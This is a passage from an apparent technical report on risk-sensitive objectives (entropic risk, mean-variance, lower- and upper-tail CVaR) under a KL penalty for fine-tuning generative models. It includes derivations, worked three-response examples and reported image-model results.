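In their experiments, the choice of divergence involved a trade-off between accuracy and variety. On the Anthropic HH dialogues with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the ordinary KL penalty gave the highest alignment accuracy (67.2 percent) and the lowest entropy of generated responses (12.25), while the forward KL penalty gave 54.3 percent and 13.01. The Jensen–Shannon divergence came close to ordinary KL on both measures. The trade-off is consistent with the table, where forward KL leaves more probability on responses that the reward disfavors, but one model and one dataset cannot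 establish how large it is elsewhere.

### The penalty as an adversary

Regularization also has a reading in which nobody is fond of risk. Imagine an adversary who lowers the reward of each response by $\Delta(y)$, where negative values are increases. Apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to $\Delta$ in place of $r$ and rearrange:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \Delta] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big].$$

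If the adversary must keep $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}] \leq 1$, the last term cannot be negative, so the regularized objective is a lower bound on the policy's mean reward after the perturbation. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this constraint and shows that the bound is tight. The worst perturbation is $\Delta = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is also the implied reward in DPO. The normalization that Rafailov and colleagues use to pick one reward from each equivalence class is the adversary's constraint with equality.

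At the optimum, the adversary lowers A's reward by 0.913 and raises B's by 0.087 and C's by 4.087. Every response then has the same perturbed reward, 1.087. Brekelmans and colleagues call this indifference, after the property of mixed strategies in game theory. When a penalty such as chi-squared gives a response zero probability, that response's perturbed reward can be lower than the common value.

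Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, give a version for general convex penalties in which the adversary moves first. The adversary picks a whole reward function $r'$, the agent then maximizes $r'$ with no penalty, and the adversary pays for the distance between $r$ and $r'$. For one prompt and a KL penalty the adversary minimizes

$$\max_y r'(y) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(r-r')/\beta} - 1\big].$$

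Lowering any response's reward below the maximum increases the adversary's penalty with no benefit, so the best $r'$ is a constant $\eta$. This leaves the minimization over $\eta$ from the risk formula, where the reference level is the adversary's constant reward. Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularized policy is still optimal for the adversarial reward when the penalty is removed. This result is weak for a single prompt, because every policy is optimal for a constant reward.

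The protection covers fewer reward errors than the word "adversary" suggests. By Jensen's inequality, the constraint implies $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta] \leq 0$, so the adversary can never lower the mean reward of the reference policy. Brekelmans and colleagues also stress that decreases for some responses must come with increases for others. The set therefore excludes a reward model that overrates A by 1 and is right about B and C. The inequality above still applies to this model, with a deduction of $4\log(0.3\,e^{1/4} + 0.7) = 0.327$, and guarantees the Gibbs policy a true mean reward of at least 0.760. The actual value is 0.856. The deduction is the same risk-seeking certainty equivalent as before, now applied to the reward error.

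The two readings are compatible because they compare 1.087 with different things. Under the reference policy the mean reward is 0.9, and the excess of 0.187 is the value of being able to steer toward the better samples. Under the optimal policy the mean reward is 1.233, and the shortfall of 0.146 is the allowance for errors in the reward. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \;\leq\; \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r],$$

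where the gaps are $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$ on the left and $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on the right. Lowering $\beta$ makes the value more risk-seeking about reference samples and also shrinks the decreases in reward that the policy can withstand.

Both interpretations require exchanging the agent's maximization with the adversary's minimization. This is valid here because the perturbed objective is linear in the policy and convex in the perturbation, but it can fail when the objective is averse to the risk in the policy's own samples.

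## Risk aversion over which response the policy produces

Suppose every response has a known reward, and the only uncertainty is which response the policy will draw. With the prompt left out of the notation, a developer who dislikes that uncertainty maximizes

$$J_\rho(\pi) = \rho_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

When $\rho$ is an optimized certainty equivalent, the optimal policy still has the Gibbs form, but with a concave utility of the reward in place of the reward. This utility is applied to gains and losses measured from a level that the policy itself determines.

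### The optimal policy for an optimized certainty equivalent

Write the optimized certainty equivalent as a maximum over $\eta$ and put it into the objective:

$$\max_\pi J_\rho(\pi) = \max_\pi\max_\eta\Big\{\eta + \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(r-\eta)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

Two maximizations can always trade places. With $\eta$ held fixed, the maximization over $\pi$ is the ordinary KL-regularized problem for the reward $u(r(y)-\eta)$, and the Donsker–Varadhan formula supplies both its optimum and its value. Therefore

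$$\max_\pi J_\rho(\pi) = \max_\eta G(\eta), \qquad G(\eta) = \eta + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{u(r-\eta)/\beta}\big],$$

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{u(r(y)-\eta^*)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{u(r-\eta^*)/\beta}\big]}, \qquad \eta^* \text{ a maximizer of } G.$$

Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, prove the CVaR case by the same exchange. The general version and the numerical examples in this section are this report's own calculations.

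Let $\pi_\eta$ be the Gibbs policy for the reward $u(r-\eta)$. Where $u$ is smooth, the derivative of $G$ is

$$G'(\eta) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[u'(r-\eta)].$$

Since $u$ is concave with slope 1 at zero, $u'(r-\eta)$ is at least 1 for every response when $\eta$ is above the largest reward, and at most 1 when $\eta$ is below the smallest. A maximizer $\eta^*$ therefore always exists between the smallest and largest rewards. At that maximizer $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u'(r-\eta^*)] = 1$, so $\eta^*$ is the reference level of the reward under the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which itself depends on $\eta^*$.

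Taking logarithms gives the implied reward. With $V^* = G(\eta^*)$ for the optimal value,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = u\big(r(y)-\eta^*\big) + \eta^* - V^*.$$

Up to a constant, the log-ratio now recovers the utility of the reward measured from $\eta^*$. Each response is still scored on its own reward, not on the certainty equivalent of the policy's output. In the entropic case, that certainty equivalent is $\eta^*$, so individual rewards are measured as above or below it.

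The search over policies, which assign a probability to every possible text, is now a search over one number. This search needs only the rewards of samples from the reference policy. For entropic risk, a few very high rewards cannot dominate the average of $e^{u/\beta}$, as they can in the risk-neutral problem, because $u$ never exceeds $1/\lambda$.

### Entropic risk

With $u(z) = (1-e^{-\lambda z})/\lambda$, the score of a response, dropping the constant, is

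$$s(y) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda(r(y)-\eta^*)}, \qquad \frac{ds}{dr} = e^{-\lambda(r-\eta^*)}.$$

The slope is 1 at $r = \eta^*$, greater than 1 below it and less than 1 above it. A small difference in reward therefore counts about as much near $\eta^*$ as in the risk-neutral problem, but more among low-reward responses and less among high-reward ones. The condition on the level becomes $\eta^* = -\tfrac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e^{-\lambda r}]$, the entropic risk of the optimal policy.

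In the three-response example, take $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 4$. The level is $\eta^* = 1.276$, and the scores $u(r-\eta^*)$ are 0.515 for A, −0.317 for B and −70.9 for C. Dividing by 4, exponentiating and multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.3413, 0.5542 and about $2.0\times10^{-9}$, which sum to 0.8955. Normalizing gives optimal probabilities of 0.381, 0.619 and $2.2\times10^{-9}$. Compared with the risk-neutral optimum, the share of harmful answers falls from one in 28 to about two in a billion, the KL penalty rises from 0.146 to 0.442, and the mean reward rises from 1.233 to 1.381.

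The implied reward gap between A and B is 0.83, compared with a true gap of 1, and the implied gap between B and C is 70.6, compared with a true gap of 4. Someone who read these log-ratios as rewards would conclude that C is catastrophic, although most of the 70.6 comes from the developer's aversion to risk.

| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | Level $\eta^*$ | Mean reward | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
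| 0 (limit) | 0.377 | 0.587 | 0.036 | 1.233 | 1.233 | 1.087 |
| 0.1 | 0.378 | 0.593 | 0.028 | 1.224 | 1.266 | 1.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.613 | 0.0025 | 1.290 | 1.374 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 0.381 | 0.619 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 1.276 | 1.381 | 0.834 |
| 5 | 0.350 | 0.650 | ≈ 0 | 1.086 | 1.350 | 0.662 |

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, $u(z) = z - \lambda z^2/2 + \dots$ tends to $z$, so the score tends to $r - \eta^*$. The level $\eta^*$ then cancels in the normalization, and the optimal policy tends to the Gibbs policy. $G(\eta)$ tends to $\beta\log Z$ for every $\eta$, so every level is optimal in the limit. As $\lambda$ shrinks, though, $\eta^*$ approaches a specific value, the mean reward of the Gibbs policy, 1.233.

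As risk aversion increases, the best response, A, first gains probability and then loses it. A small amount of risk aversion removes C and splits its probability between A and B. Greater aversion flattens the utility above $\eta^*$ until A's advantage over B has little effect. In the limit of infinite $\lambda$, where only the worst reward matters, the optimum is the reference policy with C removed, which gives A a probability of one third.

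Under entropic risk, the score is $e^{\lambda\eta^*}$ times the fixed function $-e^{-\lambda r}/\lambda$, so the optimal policy is also the Gibbs policy for the reward $-e^{-\lambda r}/\lambda$ with KL coefficient $\beta e^{-\lambda\eta^*}$. The transformation has the same shape for every prompt, but its scale depends on how good the policy's answers to that prompt are. Unlike an added constant, this scale does not cancel when one subtracts two implied rewards, which matters for any loss built on the Bradley–Terry model.

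### Mean-variance

The theorem did not use the rule that $u$ must not decrease, so it also covers the quadratic utility $u(z) = z - \kappa z^2/2$. The condition on the level gives $\eta^* = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]$, and the score is

$$s(y) = \big(r(y)-\eta^*\big) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\big(r(y)-\eta^*\big)^2.$$

It rises until the reward reaches $\eta^* + 1/\kappa$ and then falls, because a response far above the average adds as much variance as one equally far below. With $\kappa = 1$ in the example, the mean is 1.368 and the peak is at 2.368, above the highest reward. The optimal probabilities are 0.382, 0.615 and 0.0035, close to the entropic solution for $\lambda = 0.5$.

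With $\kappa = 10$, the mean is 1.261 and the utility's peak is at 1.361, below A's reward of 2. The policy then produces A with probability 0.261, less than the reference policy's 0.30, and B with probability 0.739. Its implied reward is 1.39 higher for B than for A, although everyone agrees that A is better by 1. This is the same failure of monotonicity as in the bet on 0 or 10, but now it affects the policy. Holding the utility flat beyond its peak would correct the ranking.

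### Any smooth risk functional

The exchange of maximizations needs the special form of the optimized certainty equivalent. A weaker result holds for any risk functional that changes smoothly with the policy. Define its influence function as the rate at which the risk functional changes when a little probability moves from the current policy to one response $y$:

$$\varphi_\pi(y) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\rho\big((1-\varepsilon)\pi + \varepsilon\delta_y\big)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0},$$

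where $\delta_y$ is the policy that always produces $y$ and $\rho(\pi)$ is short for the risk functional of the reward under $\pi$. The same movement changes the KL divergence at the rate $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At an optimum no such movement can help. The KL penalty becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, so every response with a finite influence keeps some probability, and the two rates must balance exactly:

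$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \varphi_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The implied reward is the influence function of the risk functional, evaluated at the optimal policy, plus a constant. For the mean, this is the reward itself. For an optimized certainty equivalent, it is $u(r-\eta)$ up to a constant, because a small change in the maximizing $\eta$ has no first-order effect. This recovers the theorem above. In the entropic example, A has an influence of 0.515, and adding the penalty of 0.442 gives 0.957, which is four times A's log-ratio.

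Economists call this function a local utility. In 1982 Mark Machina studied people whose choices among lotteries violate expected utility but vary smoothly. Near any given lottery, such a person behaves like an expected-utility maximizer whose utility function depends on that lottery. *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* (2024) identifies these local utilities with influence functions. It also shows that together they describe the comparisons the person is sure about, meaning those that still hold after mixing both lotteries with any third. Entropic risk is the special case in which all local utilities are the same exponential function at different scales. In general their shape can also change with the distribution of rewards, so a log-ratio reveals the local utility only at the distribution the trained policy produces.

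A risk-seeking objective shows the same dependence. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study "max@k", the expected best reward among $k$ independent samples, with a KL penalty. Their optimal policy adds up the reward scale with weights that depend on the policy's own distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\Big(\frac{k}{\beta}\int_{-\infty}^{r(y)}F_{\pi^*}(t)^{k-1}\,dt\Big),$$

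where $F_{\pi^*}(t)$ is the probability that the optimal policy earns at most $t$. For rewards of 0 and 1 the objective is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and the solution is the Gibbs policy with the reward multiplied by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the optimal success probability.

With $k = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, on a prompt that the reference policy solves half the time, the multiplier is 0.31 and the success rate rises only to 0.576, compared with 0.731 for the ordinary objective. On a prompt it solves one time in a hundred, the multiplier is 2.66 and the rate rises to 0.127, compared with 0.027. Matrenok and colleagues use this to explain why training for repeated attempts shifts effort to harder problems. They also prove that $p^*$ is the only solution of its equation, a guarantee that risk-averse objectives lack.

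### Why there can be several optima

Blending two policies means choosing at random between their responses, which is different from averaging their payoffs. Suppose one bet pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and another pays the reverse. Holding half of each guarantees 0.5, which a risk-averse person prefers to either bet. Choosing one of the bets at random still gives an even chance of 0 or 1. A blended policy is like the random choice, because the user receives one response or the other, never their average. *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function* (2012) makes the same distinction for financial positions, where randomizing over distributions does not diversify a portfolio.

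An optimized certainty equivalent is convex in the policy, so randomizing between two policies never raises it above the better of the two. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the highest-reward response therefore maximizes it, whatever the degree of risk aversion. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, work with losses, which reverses the sign, and note that this property helps establish that optimal policies need not randomize. The property does not extend to every measure of risk, and *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a quantile is neither convex nor concave in the distribution.

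The KL penalty pulls toward the reference policy instead, so the objective can have several peaks. The second derivative of $G$ contains both effects:

$$G''(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[u''(r-\eta)] + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\eta}\big(u'(r-\eta)\big).$$

Concavity of the utility makes the first term negative, but the variance term is positive and grows as $\beta$ shrinks.

Two responses are enough to produce the problem. Let a good response have reward 1 and a bad one reward 0, let the reference policy produce each half the time, and set $\lambda = 10$. If $q$ is the probability of the bad response, the objective is

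$$J(q) = -\tfrac{1}{10}\log\big(q + (1-q)e^{-10}\big) - \beta\big[q\log 2q + (1-q)\log 2(1-q)\big].$$

At $\beta = 1.34$ the objective has two local maxima. Because there are only two rewards, each maximum is an ordinary Gibbs policy whose effective KL coefficient is $\beta$ divided by the gap between the two scores.

| Local optimum at $\beta = 1.34$ | Probability of the bad response | Level $\eta$ | Score gap | Effective KL coefficient | Value |
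|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the reference | 0.46 | 0.078 | 0.218 | 6.2 | 0.0734 |
| Almost no bad responses | about $e^{-1644}$ | 1.000 | 2,203 | 0.0006 | 0.0712 |

The values are equal at $\beta \approx 1.337$. Just below this coefficient, the best policy practically never gives the bad response, and just above it, the best policy gives it about 46 percent of the time. The risk-neutral optimum changes smoothly through the same range and gives the bad response about 32 percent of the time. Adding risk aversion to suppress bad responses could therefore make them more frequent.

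Entropic risk with $\lambda = 10$ is close to a worst-case criterion. When a policy fails nearly half the time, its certainty equivalent $\eta$ is about 0.08, and a reward of 1 lies on the flat part of the utility. Moving a little probability from the bad response to the good one then raises $\eta$ by only 0.22 per unit of probability, compared with 1 in the risk-neutral case. When failures have almost disappeared, $\eta$ is close to 1, a reward of 0 lies on the steep part, and the rate exceeds 2,000. The objective therefore favors staying in whichever regime the policy is already in, and the KL penalty determines which regime has the higher value.

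For this example both local maxima exist for every $\beta$ between about 0.36 and 163, so a training method that moves in small steps can stop at the worse one. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy avoids the bad response and has the value 0.307, but a small-step method that starts at the reference policy stops at $q = 0.444$, where the value is 0.075. De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues propose such a method for image and molecule generators in *Flow Density Control* (2025). It computes the influence function of the current model, fine-tunes the model on that function as if it were a reward, with a KL penalty for leaving the current model, and repeats. They prove that it converges to the best policy for concave objectives, but for other objectives only to a stationary point, where no small change helps to first order.

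De Santi and colleagues correctly list the mean minus the variance as non-concave in the distribution, but count lower-tail CVaR among the concave utilities and upper-tail CVaR among the non-concave ones. The formulas of Rockafellar and Uryasev imply the reverse, since lower-tail CVaR is a maximum of linear functions of the policy and upper-tail CVaR is a minimum. The stronger guarantee therefore does not apply to the risk-averse case. The method can still work well in that case. In a two-dimensional test with a lower-tail objective, it reduced the average cost of the worst 1 percent of samples from 262.5 to 90.0, while fine-tuning on the mean reward raised it to 288.2.

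Searching over $\eta$ avoids the trap if one scans the whole interval between the smallest and the largest reward. For entropic risk there is also a simple condition that rules out multiple peaks. At any stationary point $\mathbb{E}[u'] = 1$ and $u'' = -\lambda u'$, so

$$G'' = -\lambda + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{Var}\big(e^{-\lambda(r-\eta)}\big).$$

A variable with mean 1 that lies between $a$ and $b$ has variance at most $(b-1)(1-a)$. If the rewards span a range of width $M$, the ratio $b/a$ is $e^{\lambda M}$, and the largest possible value of this bound is $\sinh^2(\lambda M/2)$. When

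$$\beta > \frac{\sinh^2(\lambda M/2)}{\lambda},$$

every stationary point is a peak, so there can be only one. For small $\lambda$ the condition is roughly $\beta > \lambda M^2/4$. The three-response example has $M = 5$, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ the threshold is 0.64, well below $\beta = 4$. At $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 36.6, so the condition does not guarantee a single peak, although a scan of $G$ finds only one. The condition is sufficient and far from necessary. In the two-response example it requires $\beta$ above 551, while the second peak has already disappeared at 163.

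Jumps also occur in risk-sensitive planning without a KL penalty. Marthe and colleagues prove that in a finite decision process the optimal policy for entropic risk stays the same over intervals of the risk parameter and switches at isolated breakpoints. With the penalty, the policy also changes smoothly between jumps.

The preference for certainty can also amplify an error in the reward. Suppose a faulty reward model gives A a reward of 20 in the three-response example. The risk-neutral policy produces A with probability 0.982. At $\lambda = 1$, the risk-averse optimum puts essentially all its probability on A, because a policy that always earns 20 has a certainty equivalent of 20, and even a rare B would lower it a lot. Another local optimum gives A a probability of only 0.438, but its value is about 1.06, compared with 15.18 for the one concentrated on A.

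Errors that understate a reward do less damage to the optimum. Shapiro and Li show that measures such as CVaR are not statistically robust, since an arbitrarily small probability of a sufficiently extreme outcome can shift them by any amount. Entropic risk is also not robust in this sense when the policy is fixed. If C's reward fell without limit, so would the certainty equivalent of the reference policy. The optimal value at $\lambda = 1$ would stay at 0.834, because the optimal policy already gives C zero probability, at a KL penalty of $4\log(1/0.9) = 0.42$.

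### The worst-case form and the order of moves

Applied to the policy's own output, the worst-case form of entropic risk, which *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) also gives for losses, turns the problem into a game against an adversary who reweights the policy's samples:

$$\max_\pi\min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[r] + \frac1\lambda\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

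The worst-case distribution for the optimal policy is $q^*(y) = \pi^*(y)\,e^{-\lambda(r(y)-\eta^*)}$. In the three-response example with $\lambda = 1$, it lowers the probability of A from 0.381 to 0.185 and raises the probability of B from 0.619 to 0.815. It also makes C 72 times as likely, but C was so rare that this has no practical effect.

In the previous section, the adversary who perturbed rewards could move first without changing the value, because the payoff was linear in the policy. Here the term $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)/\lambda$ is convex in $\pi$, and the order of moves changes the value. If the adversary must announce $q$ before the developer chooses $\pi$, the developer can take a response that has positive probability under $q$ and make it arbitrarily unlikely under $\pi$. This sends $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ to infinity, while the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$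 stays below $4\log 10 \approx 9.2$. The min–max value is therefore infinite for every $\lambda$, but the max–min value at $\lambda = 1$ is 0.834.

The difficulty is that the adversary reweights the policy's own samples, so the policy determines which reweightings are allowed. Let $w = q/\pi$ be the weight on each sample. For any fixed $w$, the payoff is linear in $\pi$, but $w$ must satisfy $\mathbb{E}_\pi[w] = 1$, a constraint that changes with the policy. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ for this constraint and minimizing over $w$ gives $\eta + \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(r-\eta)]$, which is then maximized over both $\eta$ and $\pi$. The theorem at the start of this section exchanges the order of only these two maximizations.

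For risk-seeking functionals, the adversary's minimization over weights becomes a maximization, and $\eta$ enters through a minimum. The objective is then concave in the policy, and a minimax theorem justifies the exchange, as Wang, De Santi and colleagues prove for upper-tail CVaR. The difficulty also does not arise when the adversary cannot reweight the policy's own draw. In the control problems of Bhole and colleagues, the adversary changes only how the environment responds to an action. Each action then has its own risk-adjusted value, the objective is linear in the policy apart from the KL penalty, and the optimum is an ordinary Gibbs policy.

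## Maximizing the average of the worst outcomes under a KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes lower-tail CVaR treats all sufficiently good responses alike and suppresses bad ones very strongly. When bad responses are common, however, the optimal policy can be the reference policy itself.

### The optimal policy and its capped reward

With the prompt again left out of the notation, the objective is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the CVaR is that of the reward when $y$ is drawn from $\pi$. CVaR is the optimized certainty equivalent with utility $-\max(-z, 0)/\alpha$, so the exchange of maximizations in the previous section applies directly. For a fixed $\eta$, the best policy is the Gibbs policy for the reward $-\max(\eta - r, 0)/\alpha$, and what remains is a search over one number:

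$$\max_\eta G(\eta), \qquad G(\eta) = \eta + \beta\log Z_\eta, \qquad Z_\eta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{-\max(\eta - r,\,0)/(\alpha\beta)}\Big],$$

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z_{\eta^*}}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{\max(\eta^* - r(y),\,0)}{\alpha\beta}\Big).$$

This is Theorem 4.2 in Wang and colleagues' 2026 work on tail-aware fine-tuning. They swap the two letters, using $\alpha$ for the KL coefficient and $\beta$ for the tail level.

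Let $\pi_\eta$ be the Gibbs policy for a given $\eta$, and let $P_\eta$ be the probability that its reward falls below $\eta$. Then $G'(\eta) = 1 - P_\eta/\alpha$. If rewards vary continuously, the derivative is zero where a fraction $\alpha$ of the policy's responses have reward below $\eta$, so $\eta^*$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the reward under the optimal policy. It is generally higher than the $\alpha$-quantile under the reference policy, because training makes low-reward responses less likely.

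Since $-\max(\eta^* - r, 0) = \min(r, \eta^*) - \eta^*$, the optimal policy is also the Gibbs policy for the capped reward $\min(r, \eta^*)$ with the smaller KL coefficient $\alpha\beta$. Up to a constant, its implied reward is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{\min(r(y),\,\eta^*)}{\alpha} + \text{constant}.$$

All responses with rewards above $\eta^*$ gain probability by the same factor $1/Z_{\eta^*}$ and keep their reference proportions, so their individual rewards cannot be inferred from the policy. Below $\eta^*$, differences in reward count $1/\alpha$ times as much as in the risk-neutral problem.

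In the three-response example with $\beta = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the level is $\eta^* = 1$, the reward of the ordinary answer B. A and B keep their 1 : 2 reference ratio, and the factor for C is $e^{-4/0.2} = e^{-20}$, so the optimal probabilities are about 1/3, 2/3 and $2\times10^{-10}$. A and B have the same implied reward, although A is better by 1. The implied rewards of B and C differ by 80, although the true difference is 4.

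The next table, calculated for this report like the other examples in this section, compares results at different tail levels $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the mean and the optimum is the Gibbs policy.

| $\alpha$ | Level $\eta^*$ | A | B | C | Implied gap A–B | Implied gap B–C | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or more | 0.377 | 0.587 | 0.036 | 1 | 4 | 1.087 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.407 | 0.570 | 0.023 | 1.43 | 5.71 | 0.777 |
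| 0.5 | 1 | 0.328 | 0.657 | 0.015 | 0 | 8 | 0.638 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.666 | 0.0007 | 0 | 20 | 0.582 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | $2\times10^{-10}$ | 0 | 80 | 0.579 |

At $\alpha = 0.7$ the level still equals A's reward, so the preference for A remains and is stronger than in the risk-neutral case. Near $\alpha = 0.63$ the level drops from 2 to 1, and A's probability falls from 0.42 to 0.33. The drop is sudden because $G$ has peaks at 2 and 1, and the peak at 1 becomes the higher one.

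### One search and one fine-tuning run

Wang and colleagues turn the formula into a two-stage method. First, they sample responses from the reference model, score them and search for the $\eta$ that maximizes $G$. Then they fine-tune the model once, using any existing method for maximizing the KL-regularized mean reward, with $-\max(\eta^* - r, 0)/\alpha$ in place of $r$. The search takes little compute because the same scored samples are reused for every candidate $\eta$.

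A small error in the level has a limited effect on the target policy. Wang and colleagues prove a bound for the upper tail, and the same steps for the lower tail show that an error of $\delta$ in $\eta^*$ gives a target policy within a KL divergence of $2\delta/(\alpha\beta)$ of the correct one. With $\alpha\beta = 0.2$, as in the example, an error of 0.01 gives a KL divergence of at most 0.1. The bound gets weaker as the tail gets smaller.

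The alternative is Flow Density Control, the more general method of De Santi and colleagues, which fine-tunes repeatedly on a linear approximation of the objective. For lower-tail CVaR, run $k$ finds the $\alpha$-quantile $\eta_k$ of the current policy $\pi_k$ and moves to

$$\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_k^{\,1-\beta/s}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/s}\;\exp\Big(-\frac{\max(\eta_k - r,\,0)}{\alpha s}\Big),$$

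where $s$ is the weight on a KL penalty for leaving $\pi_k$. Wang and colleagues derive the upper-tail version of this update and prove that their optimal policy is a fixed point of it. In a two-dimensional upper-tail test, they found that the sequence oscillates before it settles there, because each change in the policy also moves the quantile that defines the next target.

They count $K$ fine-tuning runs for Flow Density Control and one run plus the search for the two-stage method. This overstates the difference when the individual runs can be short. In the lower-tail test of De Santi and colleagues, two runs of 1,000 gradient steps lowered the tail cost to 90.0 in 88 seconds, but five runs of 100 steps reached the same figure in 25 seconds. The more important difference is that the search can compare distant values of $\eta$, while Flow Density Control follows a path from the reference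 policy.

With smaller steps, the tail cost did not fall steadily. De Santi and colleagues measured 254, 241, 167, 289, 271, 85 and 97 after zero to six runs. Each figure comes from 1,000 samples, so only about ten fall in the worst 1 percent, and some of the variation is probably noise. Over five random seeds, the tail cost was 221.1 ± 73.2 after one run and 90.0 ± 0.05 after two, while fine-tuning on the mean reward gave 225.3 ± 78.9.

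The CVaR gradient that De Santi and colleagues give also lacks the factor $1/\alpha$. Using it as printed has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient by $1/\alpha$, which is 100 for a 1 percent tail.

### Tests on images

Wang and colleagues tested lower-tail training on Stable Diffusion v1-5, a text-to-image model. The reward was ImageReward, a model trained on human judgments of image quality and fit to the text, and the tail was the worst 20 percent. They estimated the level from 10,000 images and ran each method for 82 hours on one GPU. The figures after ± are the margins they report.

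| Method | Mean reward | Average of the worst 20% | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.271 ± 0.073 | −1.147 ± 0.034 | 0.350 |
| Fine-tuning on the mean | 0.852 ± 0.065 | −0.370 ± 0.035 | 0.306 |
| Flow Density Control, two runs | 0.633 ± 0.067 | −0.604 ± 0.033 | 0.321 |
| Two-stage lower-tail method | 0.850 ± 0.063 | −0.306 ± 0.032 | 0.289 |

The two-stage method had the best lower-tail reward and lost almost no mean reward. Most of the tail improvement, 0.777, came from ordinary fine-tuning on the mean. The lower-tail objective added 0.064, about twice the reported margin on either figure, and reduced diversity further.

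The effect was larger when Wang and colleagues computed the target distributions by reweighting 10,000 samples instead of training a model. The reference distribution was a two-dimensional normal, and the reward was the sum of the coordinates. Maximizing the mean raised the average of the worst 20 percent from −1.98 to 0.03. Maximizing CVaR raised it to 1.23 with nearly the same mean reward, 2.00 compared with 2.03. A neural network trained for a limited time may not reach such an optimum.

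These experiments do not show how the method works for language models. The formula does not depend on the kind of model, and for a language model the second stage could be ordinary RLHF with the capped reward. But a fixed level also needs some care when there are many prompts. The derivation gives each prompt its own $\eta^*(x)$, which requires scored samples for each prompt. If a developer instead takes the worst fraction $\alpha$ over all prompts together, one level serves every prompt, and the quantity to maximize is

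$$\eta + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\big[e^{-\max(\eta - r(x,y),\,0)/(\alpha\beta)}\big]\Big],$$

with the average over prompts outside the logarithm, because training cannot change which prompts users send. The tail then contains mostly answers to hard prompts.

### The upper tail

A developer who searches for new molecules may care only about the best few samples. Replacing lower-tail CVaR with the average of the best fraction $\alpha$ gives Theorem 4.1 of Wang and colleagues:

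$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{\max(r(y) - \eta^*,\,0)}{\alpha\beta}\Big), \qquad \eta^* \text{ minimizes } \eta + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\max(r-\eta,\,0)/(\alpha\beta)}\Big].$$

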